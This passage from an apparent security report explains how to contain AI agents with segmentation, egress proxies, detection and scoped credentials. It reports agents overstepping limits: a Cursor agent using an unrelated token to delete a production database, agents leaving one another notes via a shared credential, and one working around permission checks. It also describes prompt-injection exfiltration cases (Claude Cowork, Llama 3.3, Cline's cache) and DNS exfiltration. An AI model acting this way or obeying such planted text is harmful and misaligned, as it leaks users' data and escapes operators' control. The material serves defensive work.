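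After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in the company chat, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read the chat. The team added a canary string, unique text that would show up if an agent acted on the message. Detection made sense here because the agents could already read the prompt.

Anthropic warns that after an attack in a tool's output has led the agent to send data, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore inspects tool results before the model reads them and accepts the extra delay.

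### The "impossible or tedious" test

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* suggests asking whether each security measure makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) explains that rate limits, unusual port numbers, codes sent by text message and extra machines to pass through used to discourage attackers by making the work slow and boring, but boredom doesn't deter an AI model. Anthropic prefers measures that hold against an attacker with unlimited patience, such as credentials tied to a physical device, access tokens that expire, and the absence of a network path.

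If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past a measure, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 63%. By contrast, repeating a connection attempt doesn't help if no path exists. The firewall may still have a flaw, or a permitted system may pass the traffic on, but the attacker has to find that weakness and can't get through just by repeating the same attempt. In the loss model, q has to cover the whole attack, because a measure that looks strong against one attempt can still have a q close to 1 over many.

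Howard (2026), in *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, calls the test the most useful thing in Anthropic's paper but points out that tedious work still costs attackers money, since they pay for the tokens their models use, and that their budgets are limited. He accepts that the test is "probably true enough" for now.

Bianco, in *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, doubts that small costs deter anyone who can make a thousand attempts for pennies. He thinks wasting an attacker's time still works, because it gives defenders longer to respond. He recommends decoys such as fake credentials and fake services, which an agent is likely to try because it is thorough and lacks a person's suspicion. Any use of a decoy also sets off an alarm, and these alarms are rarely false.

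In a made-up example, a guess works once in 10,000 tries, and each try costs one cent and takes one second. The attack costs $100 on average, which is hardly a deterrent, but it takes almost three hours. Such friction raises m, and in the loss model doubling m has the same effect as halving s. With a 10-minute response, friction would have to raise the average breakout time from 29 minutes to 190 to match the boundary, so three hours would help substantially. The attacker could run 100 copies at once and finish in under two minutes for the same $100, unless the limit of one try per second applies to the account under attack rather than to each connection. However, thousands of failed guesses ought to be easy to notice.

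Slowing an attacker helps only if the attack is detected early. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, an American military handbook on protecting buildings, advises that the total delay from barriers should equal the guards' response time, measured from when the intruder is first detected. A fence that an intruder climbs unseen adds nothing to that delay. Similarly, forcing an attacker to spend three hours guessing wouldn't help the defender if nobody monitored the system.

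People who accept the test still disagree about whether network segmentation passes it. Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* lists segmentation among the measures that create friction. Anthropic calls it a backstop and recommends that each service also check the identity of every caller. AppGate's *Impossible, Not Tedious* specifically criticises "coarse segmentation" and presents the company's own access-control product as the stronger barrier. Much of this disagreement is about how finely the network is divided. If the support agent shares a zone with 20 other services, an attacker can move through them one at a time, which is tedious. A default-deny rule that leaves the agent only three connections removes the other paths.

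### When detection is the better investment

Containment can't remove access that the task needs. When it announced *Zero Trust for AI agents*, Anthropic acknowledged that traditional access controls don't stop an agent from misusing legitimate permissions. The support agent, for example, needs access to orders. Limiting how many it can read helps, but the retailer still depends on monitoring to catch misuse within that limit.

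Detection is also better for some tasks that need wide access. An agent that investigates faults across a company may have to read logs from most of its systems, so v is large. In the loss model, the 10-minute response limits losses more than the boundary does once v exceeds about 0.3. At v = 0.8, the loss is 0.81 with the boundary and still 0.33 with the response. This holds only if the harm takes time. If a single command can delete the company's data, a large v makes containment weak without making detection faster, and the operator should probably narrow the task or require approval for that command.

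When harm is slow, detection can limit more damage than even a good boundary. If the attacker needs a day on average to do the damage, a 10-minute response loses about 0.11, compared with 0.145 for the boundary. Nearly all of that 0.11 comes from attacks that nobody notices, so money is better spent on noticing more attacks than on responding faster.

Operators have even more time to respond when the harm is reversible. If a hijacked agent changes product descriptions and the retailer keeps a month of backups, a response after two days may leave the retailer with only some embarrassment and the work of restoring the descriptions. A response two days after a theft of payroll records would be useless because nobody can take back a copy. An operator can therefore put strict limits on an agent's irreversible actions and rely more on monitoring for the others.

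### Arguments from both camps

Companies that sell segmentation tend to recommend containment first, while those that sell monitoring tend to recommend faster detection. Both have reasonable arguments, but they exaggerate the need to choose between the two approaches.

*The Containment Era*, from the segmentation vendor Aviatrix, offers customers two paths, "Detect Faster" and "Contain First", and claims there is no middle ground. Its best argument is that limiting what each workload can reach works whether or not anyone has noticed a compromise. This is correct, and it is why response time doesn't affect the containment side of the loss model. But Aviatrix gives no figure for how often such limits fail, and the comparison depends on that rate. It also concedes that detection is still necessary, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that there is no middle ground.

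Bianco works for the security research group Cisco Talos and wrote his article for Splunk, which sells monitoring software. He argues that defenders can keep up if alerts arrive almost immediately, software handles routine investigations, and managers authorise certain responses in advance. People would then supervise the system and override it instead of approving each step. He also points out that an intruder must pass through several stages and can be caught at any of them. If defenders had an independent 40% chance of noticing each of five stages, they would notice 92% of attacks. This argument is strong when an intruder has to search a network, but a hijacked agent that can do its damage in one permitted step gives defenders only one chance to notice it. Bianco himself recommends microsegmentation and minimal permissions for cases where the response is too slow.

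The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents can support the case for either containment or faster detection. In *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, Cardiet (2026), writing for the detection company Vectra AI, emphasises that "detection worked" because OpenAI and Hugging Face each noticed the activity independently. She contrasts the weekend-long attack with the hour or so AI tools took to reconstruct it from 17,000 recorded events. But that hour was spent understanding the attack, not stopping it, and the agents had already reached internal datasets and credentials. Cardiet also describes a test at AISI in which a model tried to reach the institute's own infrastructure and set off an alert. No data leaked, which she attributes to the infrastructure holding.

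The practical objection to containment is that companies take years to build it. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter whose author worked on such programmes in the American government, attributes the delay to old systems, networks designed without internal divisions, slow approvals and office politics. Most organisations are still in the early stages of the official American maturity model for this kind of security. Anthropic also calls the full version a multi-year programme and recommends faster incident response, among other measures, in the meantime. It advises companies to have a model investigate every alert first, but to leave any decision to take a service offline or block a network path to people authorised in advance.

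A company that already has monitoring may therefore get results sooner by improving it than by dividing up its whole network. Containing a new agent takes much less work. The retailer can add a rule that limits the support agent to three connections without redesigning the other 37 services, and can do this before the agent reads its first message from a stranger.

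## How network segmentation cuts what an agent can reach

The rule that limits the retailer's support agent to three connections works only if it lists the right services, the network refuses all other connections, and the agent can't change the rule. The retailer also has to know what the three permitted services can connect to, because an attacker who takes over one of them can use its connections to reach other systems.

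CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), guidance from the American government's cybersecurity agency, describes four phases for introducing segmentation rules: choose what to segment, find out what it depends on, decide the rules, and deploy them. The guidance builds on *Zero Trust Architecture*, which the American standards institute NIST published in 2020. The main principle of that document is that a connection should not be trusted just because it comes from inside the company's network. The *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* from the NSA, an American intelligence agency, lists the NIST document among the foundations of the government's policy.

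NIST, as quoted by CISA, advises organisations to introduce the approach step by step and to protect their most valuable data. CISA suggests that beginners might start with whatever is easiest to move. A new agent is a good first candidate for both reasons, because it may handle valuable data and no other system depends on it yet.

### Building the rule for one agent

For a system already in use, CISA suggests tracking its communications to draw up a first list of dependencies, then checking that the list is complete. The retailer would see the message inbox, the order database and the refund queue. It would also see supporting traffic that is easy to overlook, such as name lookups, clock synchronisation, log delivery and calls to the company that hosts the language model. These connections need rules too. If the retailer forgets the rule for logs, the agent will keep working but the retailer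 won't be able to monitor it.

A recording of an agent's traffic can omit connections it needs and include ones it doesn't. Two weeks of traffic may miss the connections for a quarterly report. Because an agent chooses its own steps, the recording may also include connections that it tried once and never needed, and if an attacker has already hijacked the agent, the recording will include the attacker's connections too. Ordinary server software is more predictable, so its traffic is a fairly good guide to what it needs. For an agent, the operator should write the list of allowed connections based on the agent's task, then use the recording to find what the list missed.

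The default-deny rule has to cover outgoing connections as well as incoming ones. Many firewalls block unsolicited incoming connections but allow all outgoing ones. That gives little protection against an agent that reads hostile text, because the agent's own machine opens the connections.

CISA recommends testing a new rule in permissive mode, where the system allows forbidden connections but records them as violations. One organisation in CISA's examples refined each policy this way and had a pilot group of users check that everything still worked before enforcing the policy. Permissive mode offers no protection, so during this phase the retailer should give the agent test messages and no attachments from real customers.

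CISA distinguishes the policy decision point, which checks access requests against the rules, from the policy enforcement point, which grants or refuses access. The enforcement point sends the decision point details of each request, such as the user, the device and the type of connection. The decision point records its decision and sends it back. Neither point should run on the machine where the agent runs code. The support agent's code tool opens files from strangers, and an attacker who used one to gain administrator rights could delete a firewall rule on the same machine.

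A system prompt is an even worse place for an allowlist, because planted text can convince a model that the list has changed but can't add an entry to a firewall. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) tested seven models as the assistant on a purpose-built ticket website, where they could fetch web addresses. In one version, the system prompt listed the allowed addresses and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every attack typed directly into the chat. The researchers then planted a concert review claiming that the allowlist now included an internal administration page. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, fetched the page and gave users' personal data to the person asking about the concert in all ten trials, compared with six of ten without the allowlist. The other six models never did so with the allowlist in place. All ten trials took place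 in one conversation, so the rise from six to ten may mean little.

Finally, the agent's credentials must not allow it to edit the rule. This is easy to check for the support agent, but harder for an agent that maintains infrastructure. Many companies keep their firewall rules as text files in a code repository and apply every approved change automatically. A coding agent that can write to that repository and approve changes can open any connection, even if it has no access to the firewall itself.

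### What each mechanism checks, and where it fails

A **subnet** is a block of network addresses. A firewall between subnets checks each connection's source address, destination address and port (the number that identifies a service on the receiving machine) against its rules. Traffic between two machines in the same subnet doesn't pass through the firewall, so if the retailer keeps all 40 services in one block, a firewall at the edge can't stop the agent from reaching payroll. Address rules also go out of date. When a system moves and another takes over its old address, the rules give the new system the old one's permissions.

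**Cloud security groups** apply the same kind of rule to each virtual machine, so neighbouring machines can't connect unless a rule allows it. The cloud provider enforces the rule outside the machine, where an attacker with administrator rights on that machine can't remove it. A rule can name another group instead of an address, so it still works after a system moves to a new address. The defaults are the usual weak point. On Amazon's cloud, a new security group allows all outgoing traffic until someone deletes the default rule. Security groups there also don't filter traffic to Amazon's own name-lookup and metadata services.

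Companies often run many containers (packaged programs that share a machine's operating system) under Kubernetes, which groups them into units called pods. By default, every pod can connect to every other. A **Kubernetes network policy** selects pods by their labels and lists their permitted connections. Once a policy covers a pod's outgoing traffic, the cluster blocks any outgoing connection that no policy lists. Without a network add-on that enforces policies, Kubernetes accepts the policy but blocks nothing, and an operator will discover this only by trying a forbidden connection. Anyone who can edit a pod's labels can move the pod out of the policy's scope. Standard policies list addresses rather than domain names, which makes them awkward for outside services whose addresses change.

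**Workload-identity rules** replace the address with a certificate. Each workload receives one, usually valid for a short time, and proves that it holds the matching secret key whenever it opens a connection. The receiving side then looks up the workload's name in its list of allowed workloads. This stops another machine from posing as the support agent, but a hijacked support agent can still make its permitted connections because its certificate is still valid.

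Some products apply identity rules to individual programs. *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents* (Abrams, 2026) describes one sold by Akamai, Abrams's employer, which he says can distinguish an authorised database program from another program using the same port. The retailer could use it to let the order-lookup program reach the database while blocking the code tool on the same machine from reaching anything. Abrams also calls it a "silver bullet" against tool chaining, in which an attacker makes an agent combine two permitted tools, for example by looking up customer records and then emailing them out. He gives no measurements, and the claim seems wrong because both tools have valid identities and the rules allow each connection. He also recommends isolating tools that send data out from the systems that store it, but this won't help if the agent can carry the data from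 one to the other.

An **egress proxy** is better suited to controlling access to outside websites. The agent sends each web request to the proxy, which connects to the site on the agent's behalf only if the domain name is on an allowlist. A firewall has to block every other way out, because a program can ignore its proxy settings. When traffic is encrypted, the proxy can normally identify the site, but not the page or the data the agent sends, unless it also decrypts the traffic. Without decryption, it therefore does little to prevent misuse of a permitted site.

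**DNS filtering** works earlier, when a program looks up the numeric address behind a domain name. The filter blocks lookups of names that aren't on its list. It can't replace a firewall, because a program that already has the numeric address doesn't need a lookup, but it closes a gap that firewalls often leave. A hijacked agent can encode a password, put it at the start of a name under a domain the attacker owns, and look up that name. The company's own lookup server then passes the query to the attacker's server, so the password leaves the network without the agent connecting to the attacker.

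Programs on a cloud machine can get details about the machine from the **cloud metadata service**, at a fixed local address. If the machine has been given a role in the cloud account, those details include temporary credentials for the account, so a hijacked agent might need only a request or two to obtain permissions that nobody meant it to have. Amazon's newer version requires the caller to request a session token first, which stops many attacks that can only make a server fetch an address, but an agent that runs code can request the token too. The operator should switch the service off for the agent's machine, or block the agent's code from reaching the address if other software on the machine needs the service. Giving the machine's role almost no permissions limits the damage if the block fails.

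CISA expects most organisations to combine several mechanisms, since none suits every environment. The retailer could run the support agent on a virtual machine with its own security group, with outgoing rules that allow only the three services and the supporting connections. It could also give the agent a filtered lookup server and remove its access to the metadata service. It would need an egress proxy only for traffic to the language model's host.

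### Counting what the agent can reach

To see how far an attacker could get under all these rules together, the retailer can draw the network as a graph, with a point for each service and an arrow for each permitted connection. Suppose an attacker who controls the support agent tries once to take over the server behind each service within reach, and assume for illustration that each attempt has a 0.2 chance of success. Controlling a server would give the attacker more than the read and write access that the agent's job already allows.

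On the flat network, the agent can reach all 40 services:

40 × 0.2 = 8 services lost on average

Segmentation leaves three. But one of them, the refund queue, runs on a server that can connect to six more services, including payments and accounts. To take one of those six, the attacker has to take the refund queue first and then succeed again, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04:

3 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.04 = 0.84

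If the retailer cuts those six onward links, only the direct connections count:

3 × 0.2 = 0.6

The rule for the agent lists three services, but the attacker can reach nine through onward links. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, the six unlisted services raise the expected loss by 40%. For a success probability of a, the expected loss is 3a + 6a², so onward links matter more as the attacker gets better. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts on each service, instead of one, succeeds against each with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.9.

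| Network | Services within reach | Average loss at a = 0.2 | Average loss at a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40 | 8 | 36 |
| Three permitted, one of which connects to six more | 9 | 0.84 | 7.6 |
| Three permitted, one of which connects to a backup server that connects to the other 36 | 40 | 0.93 | 29.8 |
| Three permitted, no onward links | 3 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

The backup server is the most worrying case. It hardly changes the average when an attacker makes one weak attempt per service, but it leaves the retailer's network nearly as exposed to a persistent attacker as it would be without segmentation. This is true even though the agent's own rule still lists only three connections.

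To find such paths, the operator lists the services the agent is permitted to connect to, adds everything those services can connect to, and repeats until the list stops growing. The firewall rules won't show all the links. A password that opens two systems links those systems, and a channel that two agents read links those agents. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns that the output of one compromised model can become malicious input for the next. Anthropic's incident agent used this kind of link when it asked another agent for a fix.

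An onward link can sometimes be cut without losing the function that depends on it. Approved refunds have to reach the payment system, but the payment system can collect them from the queue, so the queue's server never needs to open a connection to it. An attacker would then have to hide the attack inside a refund record, which is possible but much harder.

### Evidence from two real networks

The gap between direct and onward connections also appears in real networks. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) compared two organisations' networks before and after microsegmentation. One of its four authors works for ditno, which sells segmentation software.

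| Measure | University, 300 machines | Life-care organisation, 238 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted direct connections, flat | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Permitted direct connections, segmented | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in direct connections | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Fall in pairs of machines with any path between them | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Average steps between connected machines, segmented | 2.14 | 2.17 |

Nearly all the direct connections disappeared, but at the university an intruder could still get from almost any machine to almost any other through one or two others. The researchers attribute this to management services such as logins, backups, clock synchronisation and name lookup, which connect to a large part of the network. The hypothetical retailer's backup server has the same effect. An operator who reports only the fall in direct connections would greatly overstate how much the network's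 structure has changed.

For the university, Basta and colleagues also built an attack graph, which combines a scan for known vulnerabilities with the firewall rules to find the sequences of steps an attacker could take. With segmentation, the number of shortest attack paths fell from about 1.6 million to 3,455, and their average length doubled from 5 steps to 10. The easiest attack still took two steps. The estimated probability that an attacker compromises a given resource fell by only 20% on average. On one machine, it fell from 0.8 to 0.64.

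The 20% is probably more useful to a defender than the 99% fall in paths, because an attacker needs only one path that works. Segmentation left every software flaw in place and changed only who could reach it. Both figures come from a model, not from actual attacks on the networks, and the "before" state is partly an assumption. In the model, every machine on a flat network could connect to every other on all 65,535 ports. Real networks are rarely that open, even without microsegmentation, so all the reductions are probably somewhat too large.

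Restricting ports still helps in a way that the averages don't show. The researchers give the example of SMBGhost, a 2020 flaw in Windows file sharing that let an attacker run code on the target. If the rules let other machines reach a database server only on its database port, nobody can use the flaw against that server, even before a patch exists.

### Simulated attacks

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the American military, simulated attacks to see how segmentation affects an organisation's work (Wagner, Şahin and colleagues, 2017, *Quantifying the mission impact of network-level cyber defensive mitigations*). They modelled 250 machines at a centre that plans military flights. Teams of three users pass each plan through a series of databases, which takes three days if nothing interrupts them. When an attacker compromises a machine, nobody can use it until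 the defenders have cleaned it.

Over 1,500 simulated runs, machines on the unsegmented network were available 85.2% of the time and attacks delayed the work by 9 days on average. With four segments, availability rose to 96.8% and the delay fell to about 9 hours. The real difference may be larger, because the simulation stopped after 30 days and many teams on the unsegmented network hadn't finished by then.

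Four finer designs also shortened the delay, to between 10 hours and 2.4 days, but two of them had slightly lower average availability than no segmentation. None shortened the delay as much as the simple four-segment design, so an operator can't assume that more segments are better.

Even the most aggressive of these attackers took weeks to infect the whole network, while a hijacked agent could try every service on the retailer's flat network in under a minute. The defenders in the simulation had time to clean one segment before the infection reached the next, but defenders may not have that time in an attack that takes minutes. So the study is better evidence that segmentation helps than of how much it helps.

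Wagner, Şahin and colleagues had a search program design the segments in a related simulation, described in *Automatic Generation of Cyber Architectures Optimized for Security, Cost, and Mission Performance*. The program started with an unsegmented network and repeatedly split or merged segments, changed the connections between them, or adjusted how often the defenders patched software and cleaned machines. The researchers took the rates at which new flaws, patches and exploits appear largely from published vulnerability data.

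| What the program optimised | Resulting design | Share of time an attacker held the average segment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost only | One segment | 67% |
| Uninterrupted work only | One segment, with less patching and cleaning | 81% |
| Security only | Nine segments | 16.5% |
| All three, about equally | Fewer segments, some several steps from the internet | 13.0% |

The program found a safer network when it optimized for security, cost and interruptions together than when it optimized for security alone. The security-only search therefore missed a better design, which is unsurprising given that each search ran for only 50 steps. The measure also averages over segments regardless of what they contain, so adding a few well-hidden segments improves the score even if the valuable data is elsewhere.

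Depth helped because the attacker had to exploit a new software flaw at every step inward. A hijacked agent might not need to if it finds a shared configuration file containing a password for several systems. It could then use the password to move through those systems, provided that the network rules allow the connections. Segmentation in depth therefore depends on each segment having its own credentials.

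Evidence from real networks is more limited than evidence from simulations. CISA describes three organisations that introduced microsegmentation. One rebuilt the network in its own buildings, one made the change while moving to the cloud, and one had many branch offices and remote workers. These accounts are useful for planning the stages of the work, but they give no figures for intrusions before and after microsegmentation.

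### Attacks that the network layer doesn't stop

A network rule checks where a connection goes but usually not what it carries. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian use this difference to sort the ways a hijacked model can attack the software around it. They argue that default-deny egress works against attacks that need to reach a forbidden destination, but helps less when the harm stays inside the application or happens in a user's browser.

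| Attack | What happens | Effect of default-deny egress |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side request forgery | The agent fetches an internal address for an outsider | Blocks it if the address is on another machine |
| XML external entities | A document makes the software reading it fetch an internal resource | Blocks fetches from other machines |
| Command injection | A tool runs the attacker's commands | Doesn't stop the commands, but stops the tool from connecting onward |
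| SQL injection | The agent sends a harmful query to a database it may use | Little |
| Insecure direct object reference | The agent requests a record that belongs to someone else | Little |
| Cross-site scripting | The agent writes a script that runs in a user's browser | Little |

The support agent's permitted connection to the order database exposes it to the attacks in the lower half of the table. The application has to enforce the limits on that connection, for example with a read-only database account and a check that each order belongs to the customer who wrote in.

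The experiment with the ticket website also shows a limitation in the first row. The administration pages that Llama 3.3 opened ran on the same machine as the assistant's tool for fetching addresses. Requests from a machine to itself never cross the network, so a firewall elsewhere can't block them. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking addresses that point back to the same machine, along with private ones, and having the application build each web address from a checked event name instead of accepting one from the model. The operator can also run the agent on a machine with nothing else on it, and require a login for every administration page, even those that only local programs can reach.

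### Upkeep and broken applications

Small segments limit lateral movement more than large ones, but CISA warns that they are also harder to design, deploy and maintain. Large segments need more monitoring because they give an intruder more room to move. The Lincoln Laboratory researchers built a similar trade-off into their search program by assuming that the maintenance burden rises slowly up to about ten segments and steeply after that. They did not measure this, but it fits the common experience that people stop understanding a rule set once it grows large enough.

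Some segmentation products need software on every machine, which many industrial devices and older servers can't run. CISA suggests restricting traffic to and from such devices at the network level instead. These devices often have weak protection of their own, so they are the machines an operator would least want an agent to reach.

The network rules have to change whenever the agent's work does. If the retailer gives the support agent a tool for tracking parcels, the agent needs a fourth connection, and if the retailer later drops the tool, somebody has to remember to close that connection. CISA recommends defining and testing network rules as part of the process that deploys each application, so that the two change together. The same process could also recount the services the agent can reach, because a new connection between two other systems can add to them even if nobody has changed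 the agent's own rule.

A missing rule can also break an application. CISA advises organisations to prepare a way to reverse each change, publish what they have changed, and give users somewhere to report problems. When ordinary software is wrongly blocked, it returns an error and the work stops until someone fixes the rule. An agent may keep trying to finish the task and look for another route to the same data, much as Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks. A blocked agent should therefore get a plain message saying that the rule is deliberate and naming a person who can change it. The operator should treat repeated attempts to get round the rule as a possible compromise.

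## What an agent can still do through its permitted connections

The retailer's network rule limits the support agent to three services, but each of them can do more than the agent's job requires. The retailer permitted the inbox connection so that the agent could read customers' messages, but the same mail server also sends, forwards and deletes messages. If each service offers four operations (reading, creating, changing and deleting), the rule permits 12 operations. The job needs only three: reading messages, reading orders and creating draft refunds. A hijacked agent can try the other nine over connections that the firewall allows.

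### Files that left through an approved domain

A proxy checks the traffic leaving Claude Cowork's virtual machine against an allowlist. The list included Anthropic's API, the web address where programs call its models and store files, because Cowork needs it to run. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could steal files through that address.

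In the demonstration, a user connects a folder of property documents and uploads a file of a kind people share online. The file contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Following the instructions, Claude uses the key to upload a loan estimate from the folder. The attacker can then use an ordinary customer account to open the estimate, which includes partial social security numbers. No step required the user's approval. PromptArmor, which monitors AI products for companies that buy them, ran this version on Claude Haiku, a small model. In another test, the much stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records in the same way.

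| Question about the upload | Did the proxy check it? | Answer in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Which domain receives it? | Yes | Anthropic's API, an approved domain |
| Which function does it use? | No | File storage |
| Whose account does it go to? | No | The attacker's |
| What does it contain? | No | A loan estimate from the user's folder |

The proxy applied its rule correctly, and Anthropic says the sandbox "worked perfectly". The company had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capability, because approving a domain approves every function reachable there. In this case, approving the API meant approving uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

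Anthropic had received a warning about this. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described the same weakness in the code tool of the claude.ai chat product. The tool's default network setting was called "Package managers only", but the first domain on its list of allowed domains was Anthropic's API, which accepted uploads of up to 30 megabytes each. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model-safety issue outside the scope of its vulnerability-reporting programme. Five days later it accepted that such reports were in scope and blamed a process error.

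The first classification had some basis, since the attack depends on the model obeying planted text. Claude refused many versions, which made the theft tedious, but a reworded version eventually worked reliably.

### Tying traffic to its own session

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to the API. The proxy allows only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for its session, so it rejects an upload that uses an attacker's key. It also blocks request settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from the web, because an agent might otherwise use those servers to reach sites that aren't on its allowlist.

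Anthropic couldn't make the same check on its servers, because an upload with a valid customer key looks identical there whether it comes from the customer or from a hijacked Cowork session on someone else's computer. The two can be distinguished only where the request starts. Embrace The Red had proposed much the same remedy in October: letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

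A hijacked agent that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine might be able to disable or bypass a proxy running there. A proxy on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, would be harder to attack and could probably still identify the session.

The repair also covers only Anthropic's own API. Embrace The Red warned that other domains on the default list might allow similar thefts. The list included GitHub, where developers store and share code, and two public package registries. Anyone can open an account and publish on these sites, so a rule that permits the whole domain may permit uploads to a stranger's account.

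The retailer has this problem with the company that hosts its language model, the only outside destination on its list. The retailer can send the agent's model calls through a proxy that adds the retailer's own key, discards any other key and blocks every function except the model call. The proxy can read what it forwards because it opens the encrypted connection to the host itself.

Allowing specific functions instead of whole domains also helps when a service changes. Anthropic points out that an operator can inspect a locally installed tool and lock its version, whereas the owner of a remote tool can change what it does after the operator has approved it. If the owner adds a function, a domain rule would permit it, while a function rule would block it until someone adds it to the list.

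### Shared services as bridges

Two environments with no network path between them can still exchange data through a shared service if one can write something that the other later reads. An attacker can use this to pass instructions or altered programs from the less trusted environment to the more trusted one, and secrets can leak in the other direction if the more trusted environment can write to the service.

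| Shared service | What can cross |
|---|---|
| Package mirror (a company's own copy of public software packages) | Altered packages, or messages saved as files |
| Build cache | Altered files that a trusted job later runs |
| Message queue | Hostile text inside an ordinary record |
| Logs | Passwords that a program printed by mistake, or planted text for an agent that investigates faults |
| An agent's saved memory | Planted text that later sessions load again |

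An agent can misuse its permitted connections without exploiting a software flaw. OpenAI found that its agents in separate runs had left one another notes in a shared package service, using a credential they all held. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) therefore counts package mirrors and similar stores as part of the security boundary. Saved memory is easy to overlook as a connection because it links an agent to its own later sessions. Anthropic warns that an injection that reaches an agent's memory or standing instructions returns every time the agent starts.

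At Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent, a cache connected two automated jobs. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. In December 2025, Cline set up a job on GitHub in which Claude sorted incoming problem reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands while reading it. The job's permissions looked modest, since it could read the code but not change it, and could write only to the reports. A separate job published a new version of Cline every night, using credentials it held.

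Both jobs used the same cache, which stores files so jobs don't have to download them again. An attacker who hijacked the sorting agent could plant altered files there, and the nightly job would load and run them in the same environment as its publishing credentials. A diagram of the two jobs' permissions would have shown no connection between them.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. After several messages went unanswered, he published it in *Clinejection* on 9 February, and Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes. On 17 February somebody released an unauthorised version of Cline using a publishing token that Cline had failed to cancel. The version stayed available for about eight hours. It installed a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for and did no other harm.

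SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. But Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, which suggest that someone had tampered with the cache. The route through the cache certainly existed, and an intruder probably used it.

### Remove, restrict, copy or filter

If a shared service only saves time, removing it is the safest choice. Cline no longer uses the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. Khan had recommended this change, reasoning that a trustworthy release is worth a few extra minutes of build time.

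If the agent needs to read from the service but not write to it, the operator can make its access read-only. GitHub did this for its caches in June 2026, according to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). A job now gets read-only access if someone outside the project's team can trigger it and it would otherwise write to the main branch's cache, which trusted jobs also use. This causes little disruption, because an affected job logs a warning and continues without saving its files to the cache. A project that still wants those files cached needs a separate, trusted job to save them.

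Jobs that start on a schedule or when a team member changes the code can still write to the cache. If a team member's coding agent is hijacked, it can start these jobs because its changes count as the team member's. Untrusted jobs with read-only access can also still read any password that a trusted job leaves in the cache.

Giving each task a separate copy of the cache stops files from passing between tasks in either direction, but it takes more storage and slows starts. Using different key names doesn't enforce this separation. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* recommends short-lived cache keys (the names under which jobs store files) that are specific to each job. But Khan explains that at Cline any job could write under any key, so an attacker who could work out the release job's key could still have used it. The documentation also recommends signing cached files and verifying the signature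 before use, which is stronger protection as long as the agent can't access the signing secret.

Some services have to accept writes from an agent, but the operator can still filter those writes by type of action. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent read a code project but not change it directly. The system holds the agent's proposed changes until the agent has finished. It then discards changes of any type the project's owner hasn't allowed, enforces a maximum number (for example, three proposed code changes per run), and removes web links and secrets from the text.

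Filters of this kind are good at limiting the type and number of actions. They are worse at checking content, because a secret that the agent has encoded or paraphrased may not match any of the filter's patterns. The retailer could let the support agent create at most 20 draft refunds an hour, each for an existing order and no more than the order's price. That rule would prevent large numbers of false refunds, but staff would still have to notice a single plausible one.

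### Credentials that join separate systems

An agent with a credential can reach every system that accepts it, and no network map shows that access. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a single command from the agent deleted the company's live database and its attached backups.

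*A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup’s Saturday Morning Operations* (2026) explains that the agent ran into a credential problem and looked for its own way around it. It found a token meant for managing web domains in a file unrelated to the task. The hosting company, Railway, accepted that token for any operation, including deletion. The token also worked on both staging and the live system, even though they were separate environments. Some customers reportedly lost access to reservations. Railway later said it had recovered the data, according to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*.

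No attacker was involved, and nine seconds was too short for a person to respond. Segmentation might not have helped either, because hosting companies usually accept control commands from anywhere on the internet. Even a strict allowlist would have let the command through if the agent's real task required a connection to Railway.

A token can permit more than its name suggests. Cline had separate tokens for its nightly test versions and its full releases, but a nightly token could also publish to every user. Khan found that the two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and the registry for its command-line program ties it to the package. Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release. Khan's remedy was to publish nightly versions under a different name from a different account.

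An operator can find such links by listing every credential the agent could read, every system that accepts each one, and every action it allows there. A password that works on ten of the retailer's 40 services links 45 pairs of services (10 × 9 ÷ 2). Network rules can still block some of those links, but only if the operator knows they exist.

### What three protections for credentials fail to stop

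An operator can keep a secret outside the agent's environment, make it expire quickly, or restrict it to one action. These protections fail in different situations.

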